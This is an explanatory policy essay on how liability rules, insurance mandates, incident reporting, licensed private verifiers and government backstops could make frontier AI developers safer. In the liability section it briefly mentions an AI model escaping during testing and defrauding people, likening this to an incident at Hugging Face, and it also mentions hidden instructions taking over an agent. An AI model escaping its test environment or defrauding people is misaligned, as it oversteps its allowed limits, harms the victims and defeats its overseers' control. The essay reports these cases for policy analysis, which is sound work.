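Some reformers want to go further and make AI developers strictly liable. American law already imposes strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger has to pay for injuries to the neighbors, however careful they were. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to these activities.

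Strict liability could also change what insurers spend money on. Trout, who works for the AI insurer AIUC, warns that insurers can sometimes save more by spending on lawyers than on safety. Suppose an insurer expects to pay $10 million in claims and has $1 million to spend on reducing them. Lawyers who keep evidence of carelessness out of court would save it $5 million, while better safeguards would save $3 million. The insurer would hire the lawyers under a negligence rule, but strict liability would make safeguards the better investment because hiding carelessness would save little.

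Trout's evidence comes from workers' compensation. States made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. But machinery also improved in those years, and without similar uninsured workplaces to compare against, nobody can say how much of the fall insurers caused.

Ball's main objection is to holding AI developers liable when customers misuse their models. Nobody can sue the phone company because a swindler used a telephone, and Ball thinks AI will become just as basic to the economy. Ball imagines that humans are still unreasoning apes until someone discovers a spring whose water gives them intelligence. If the seller of the water were liable for everything its drinkers did, nobody would sell it. Ball also expects victims to sue whoever has the most money. The Chinese startup behind the AI agent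 Manus built it partly on an Anthropic model, which made Anthropic the easiest target for any lawsuit, whether or not it was to blame.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Ball thinks a developer probably should be liable if its model escapes during testing and defrauds people. That is close to what happened to Hugging Face a year later. Lawmakers could start by making developers strictly liable for what their models do during tests, which would avoid the problem of misuse. They would still have to address cases where the victim, like Hugging Face, decides not to sue.

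Liability has other limits, some of which its supporters acknowledge. Weil points out that developers might move to countries with weaker rules, and that court judgments are hard to enforce against foreign companies with few local assets. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar whom Weil (2025) answers in *The case for AI liability*, fears that different liability rules in every state would hurt small developers most.

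Some harms would be too large for any company to pay for, so Weil proposes adding punitive damages when a smaller accident could have become a catastrophe. Suppose a careless practice causes 50 small accidents for every catastrophe, and the catastrophe would cost $100 billion more than the company could pay. An extra $2 billion in damages for each small accident would, on average, make the company bear the full cost. But a court would have to estimate the ratio of small accidents to catastrophes, and Weil concedes that the method fails for dangers that give no warning.

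### Counting the accidents

Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have government collect information than expand liability. They think cyber insurance would work better today if companies had been reporting attacks for the past 20 years. Congress did not pass a law requiring such reports for critical infrastructure until 2022, and the law had still not taken effect when they wrote in October 2025.

Pooled data would help because each insurer sees only a few accidents. Suppose a certain type of AI agent causes about 100 serious incidents a year. Someone with all 100 reports can estimate the underlying rate with a typical error of about 10 percent. An insurer with a twentieth of the market sees about five incidents, so its typical error is about 45 percent. It cannot tell from one year's claims whether a safeguard that prevents a third of incidents is working.

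CSIS recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology run a voluntary, anonymous database for reports of ordinary AI failures. It would be based on a system that NASA has run for the aviation regulator since 1976, which receives tens of thousands of reports a year from pilots and air traffic controllers. CSIS also recommends compulsory reporting of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Illinois already has a narrower requirement under a law signed in July 2026, which makes frontier developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

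Voluntary reporting may be harder to copy from aviation than CSIS suggests. Pilots report their mistakes partly because reporting gives them some protection from punishment by the regulator. AI companies have few safety rules to break, so they mainly fear lawsuits and bad publicity. CSIS wants Congress to bar the compulsory reports from being used in lawsuits, but this could deprive victims of evidence and so weaken liability. As a compromise, Congress could protect the report itself but let victims' lawyers obtain the company's own records.

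CSIS also argues that AI incidents are safer to disclose than cyberattacks, because an attacker gains nothing useful from learning that a chatbot invented a medical code. That is true of simple errors, but a report explaining how hidden instructions took over an agent could help other attackers until the developer fixes the weakness.

The more basic objection is that data won't show how to prevent an accident that has never happened. Schwarcz and Wolff admit that regulators, like insurers, would struggle to decide which safeguards to require. Some incidents will also go uncounted, because the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI.

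Hadfield and two colleagues proposed a related measure in 2023. Developers would register their most advanced models and confidentially tell the government how they had trained and tested them and what risks they knew of. Business customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, just as employers do for hiring people without checking that they are allowed to work. Buyers would therefore have a reason to enforce registration, even if they cared nothing about third parties. This goes further than incident reporting, because officials could stop sales of a model by suspending its registration.

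### Licensing the inspectors

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a way for government to set safety goals without writing technical rules. In their "regulatory market", the government might require that an AI model make it no easier to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. Private verifiers would work out how to test for this and compete for developers' business. Every developer covered by the law would have to hire a verifier. The government would license the verifiers and bar any whose methods failed to meet its goals.

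Requiring every AI company to have a verifier would address two problems. Companies couldn't win business by ignoring safety, and officials wouldn't need to know as much about AI as developers do. Hadfield's closest precedent is the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. But it has no competitors, so it can't show whether competition among verifiers would improve their work.

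Lawmakers have begun to adopt versions of the idea, with different incentives:

| Scheme | Must developers take part? | What they gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market | Yes | Permission to operate without penalties |
| Ball's framework | No | Protection from accident claims over customers' misuse |
| Connecticut's pilot | No | Evidence of care to use in court |
| The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress | Yes, the largest developers | Compliance with federal law |

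Connecticut passed its law in 2026. According to CSIS, the state may license up to five verifiers from July 2027, and the University of Connecticut will evaluate the results. So there is no evidence yet on how licensed AI verifiers perform.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would also require incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI supports the bill's audit requirement (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). But by mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

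Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would choose and pay their verifiers, and would therefore shop for lenient ones. The government could revoke a lenient verifier's license, but it would need much of the expertise it was trying to do without to spot the leniency. CSIS, in work that Fathom paid for, replies that the Connecticut and Ohio proposals bar verifiers' staff from working for the companies they check or owning shares in them. Those rules don't remove the incentive to win repeat business, which led New York's garages to pass cars that should have failed.

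Ball's stronger answer is that if a verifier lost its license, all its clients would lose their legal protection, so careful developers would have a reason to avoid lax verifiers. The verifier would also lose its whole business. If, for example, that business is worth $40 million and leniency would attract clients worth another $5 million, leniency is profitable unless it raises the chance of losing the license by more than about 11 percentage points. The threat therefore works only if officials catch lax verifiers fairly often. Officials may also hesitate to revoke a license if that would immediately expose several leading AI companies to lawsuits.

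The government could also change how verifiers are paid. In *Both eyes open*, Bova and colleagues (2023) study regulatory markets using evolutionary game theory, which models how firms copy successful strategies. They warn against paying verifiers only when they catch unsafe behavior, and prefer paying them regularly but withholding the money if they miss something they should have caught. This, too, requires the government to be able to discover what the verifiers missed.

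Legal protection can also weaken a developer's incentive to add safeguards. Suppose a certificate frees a developer from $5 million in expected claims over misuse. Before, it would have been worth spending $1 million on an additional safeguard that prevented $2 million of those claims, but now that safeguard would save the developer nothing. Weil therefore objects to the protection as well as to the choice of verifier. Ball would withhold protection from reckless or deceitful developers, and suggests that lawmakers could limit it to smaller accidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage.

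The advocacy group ARI wants a different design, in which government officials examine developers and make the final judgment, with private verifiers at most assisting. That removes the conflict of interest but raises Ball's worries about money and expertise again. Neither design can work much better than its tests, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what they are supposed to.

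### Making developers buy insurance

Weil would rather give the verifier's job to insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk. Frontier developers would have to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover and make sure insurers could pay, as it already does in other industries. Insurers would judge the technology, and could base the first premiums on a model's computing power, its test results and how widely the developer plans to deploy it. They could also charge more when a system is hard to evaluate, so a developer could save money by being more open.

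An insurance mandate would reach developers that have little reason to insure voluntarily because they lack the assets to pay for the harm they might cause. In Michigan, compulsory insurance with risk-based premiums helped prevent leaks from fuel tanks, though such leaks are far more common than AI catastrophes.

Trout argues that the details of the insurance mandate matter a great deal. In Trout's view, a mandate that covers only catastrophes, requires a large amount of cover and bans self-insurance is better than one that covers everyday accidents, requires little cover and lets developers insure themselves through a captive (an insurer they own). A mandate could also bring business to AIUC.

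The amount of cover matters. Insurers that owe at most $300 million, as OpenAI's do, would lose money by paying for the $2 million safeguard against a $10 billion disaster. An insurer that owed the full $10 billion would save an average of $50 million a year, and so would have good reason to insist on the safeguard or even pay for it.

Trout wants AI developers to form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders. Members would have a reason to watch each other, because they would all pay for a disaster caused by any one of them. A mutual would also be more independent than a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers, because no single company would control the board. Trout reviewed earlier research and found that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers improving safety involve mutuals. If the developers refused to form one, the government could require insurers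 to offer the coverage through a joint pool.

A mutual insurer would be harder to make work for AI companies than for the 19th-century mills that founded their own fire insurer. Only a few companies develop frontier models, so each would bear a large share of any loss. If five companies split the losses from a $10 billion disaster equally, each would owe $2 billion. They are also fierce competitors and may not want to show each other how their models work. Trout accepts that pooling does little to spread such risks, and relies instead on the insurer's incentive to prevent disasters.

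It is also unclear whether anyone can price these risks. Trout's best evidence that someone can comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated once in 20,000. The insurers turned out to be much closer. But engineers understood reactor failures better than anyone understands how an advanced AI system might fail. Trout also finds that insurers have done badly with dangers they had not anticipated, such as the attacks of September 11, 2001. Requiring them to work through possible AI disasters in advance might reduce this problem.

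An insurance mandate could also keep out small developers who cannot afford the premium. Weil replies that a company whose practices are too dangerous to insure at a price it can pay should change them. That is a fair answer if the premium reflects the risk. But if insurers charge all newcomers high premiums because they know little about them, a mandate would protect established companies from competition.

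### Who pays for the largest losses?

Weil concedes that insurers themselves could not pay all the damages they owed in the worst disasters. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and no private fund could cover an AI catastrophe of that size. Congress created a federal backstop for nuclear accidents in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, when insurers would not cover the whole risk. It did something similar for terrorism in 2002, after insurers had withdrawn from that market.

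CSIS prefers the nuclear model, in which a plant's own insurance pays first, other nuclear operators contribute next, and the government pays only after that. AIUC's July 2026 study sketched an AI version with about $500 million of private insurance, followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions. If the fund held $20 billion and an accident caused $100 billion of damage, taxpayers would pay $79.5 billion. AI companies and their insurers would bear about a fifth of the loss, so they would gain only about a fifth of what society would gain from preventing it.

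How much moral hazard a government backstop adds depends on what the developer would have paid without it. A startup with $200 million would go bankrupt either way, so the government's money would help its victims without changing its incentives much. A company as rich as Alphabet could pay most of the $100 billion. If the backstop also limited what such a company owed, the company would have less reason to be careful.

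Governments may already be providing a free backstop, because they tend to rescue disaster victims and important industries. Trout argues that explicitly promising this help would at least let governments ask for something in return. Trout (2024) proposed charging developers a compulsory fee for each large training run, based on the computing power used. This fee would discourage huge training runs, but unless it also depended on precautions, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one. America's oil spill fund has this flaw, since oil companies pay the same tax on every barrel. Trout thinks such funds make sense only alongside strict regulation.

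Weil also suggests making every frontier developer pay a share when one of them causes a catastrophe. Developers in a race mainly worry about how fast their rivals are moving, and this would give them a reason to worry about their rivals' safety too. The drawback is that a careful company would pay for a careless one's mistakes.

Private investors could carry some of the risk too. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which pay investors interest but lose them their money if a specified disaster happens. If investors demanded more interest from riskier developers, developers could pay less by becoming safer. But investors would face the same lack of data as insurers.

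CSIS proposes preparing a backstop now but activating it only once there is enough accident data to design it well. Congress would also have to define an AI catastrophe precisely to limit disputes over coverage. After the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years arguing over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion in losses. They settled in January 2024, a day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

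### Do private schemes displace regulation?

Hadfield and Freedman worry that self-regulation can reduce political support for binding rules because it looks like accountability even when it has no force. The same concern applies to the licensed verifiers they propose, which Freedman's organization promotes. If Congress made verification compulsory but the verifiers proved too lenient, lawmakers might still feel they had dealt with the problem.

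Displacement can also be written into the law. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have combined mandatory verification with a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. CSIS warns that the line between "development" and "use" is unsettled, so it is unclear which existing state laws would remain in force. Connecticut's voluntary pilot carries less of this risk because it imposes no duties on developers.

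Private safety schemes have not always displaced regulation in older industries. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program did not stop Congress from imposing accident-prevention duties, and cities turned insurers' fire codes into law. AI rules also still have public support. Hadfield and Freedman cite a survey of more than 1,500 American adults in which nearly 70 percent said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Even Amodei, whose company makes voluntary safety promises, is asking for legislation. A private scheme is less likely to displace regulation if the law that creates it also requires a public review and sets an end date, because lawmakers must then decide whether to renew it after seeing the results.

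### What do the two sides of the insurance debate agree on?

Trout and the skeptics Schwarcz and Wolff disagree about whether insurers can make AI safer, but all three want companies to disclose more about accidents and safeguards. They also support California's law requiring large AI companies to report their risks. CSIS and AIUC's study also recommend a shared incident database, though both are more optimistic about insurance than Schwarcz and Wolff are. Better data could help insurers make AI safer, and regulators could still use it if insurers fail.

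Trout reports that even skeptics accept that specialized insurers can reduce losses, with nuclear insurance as the usual example. There is more disagreement about liability. Trout and Weil want the law to hold developers responsible more clearly, so that insurers have a reason to prevent harm. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to respond to clearer liability by helping their clients avoid blame, and think California was wise to put reporting first.
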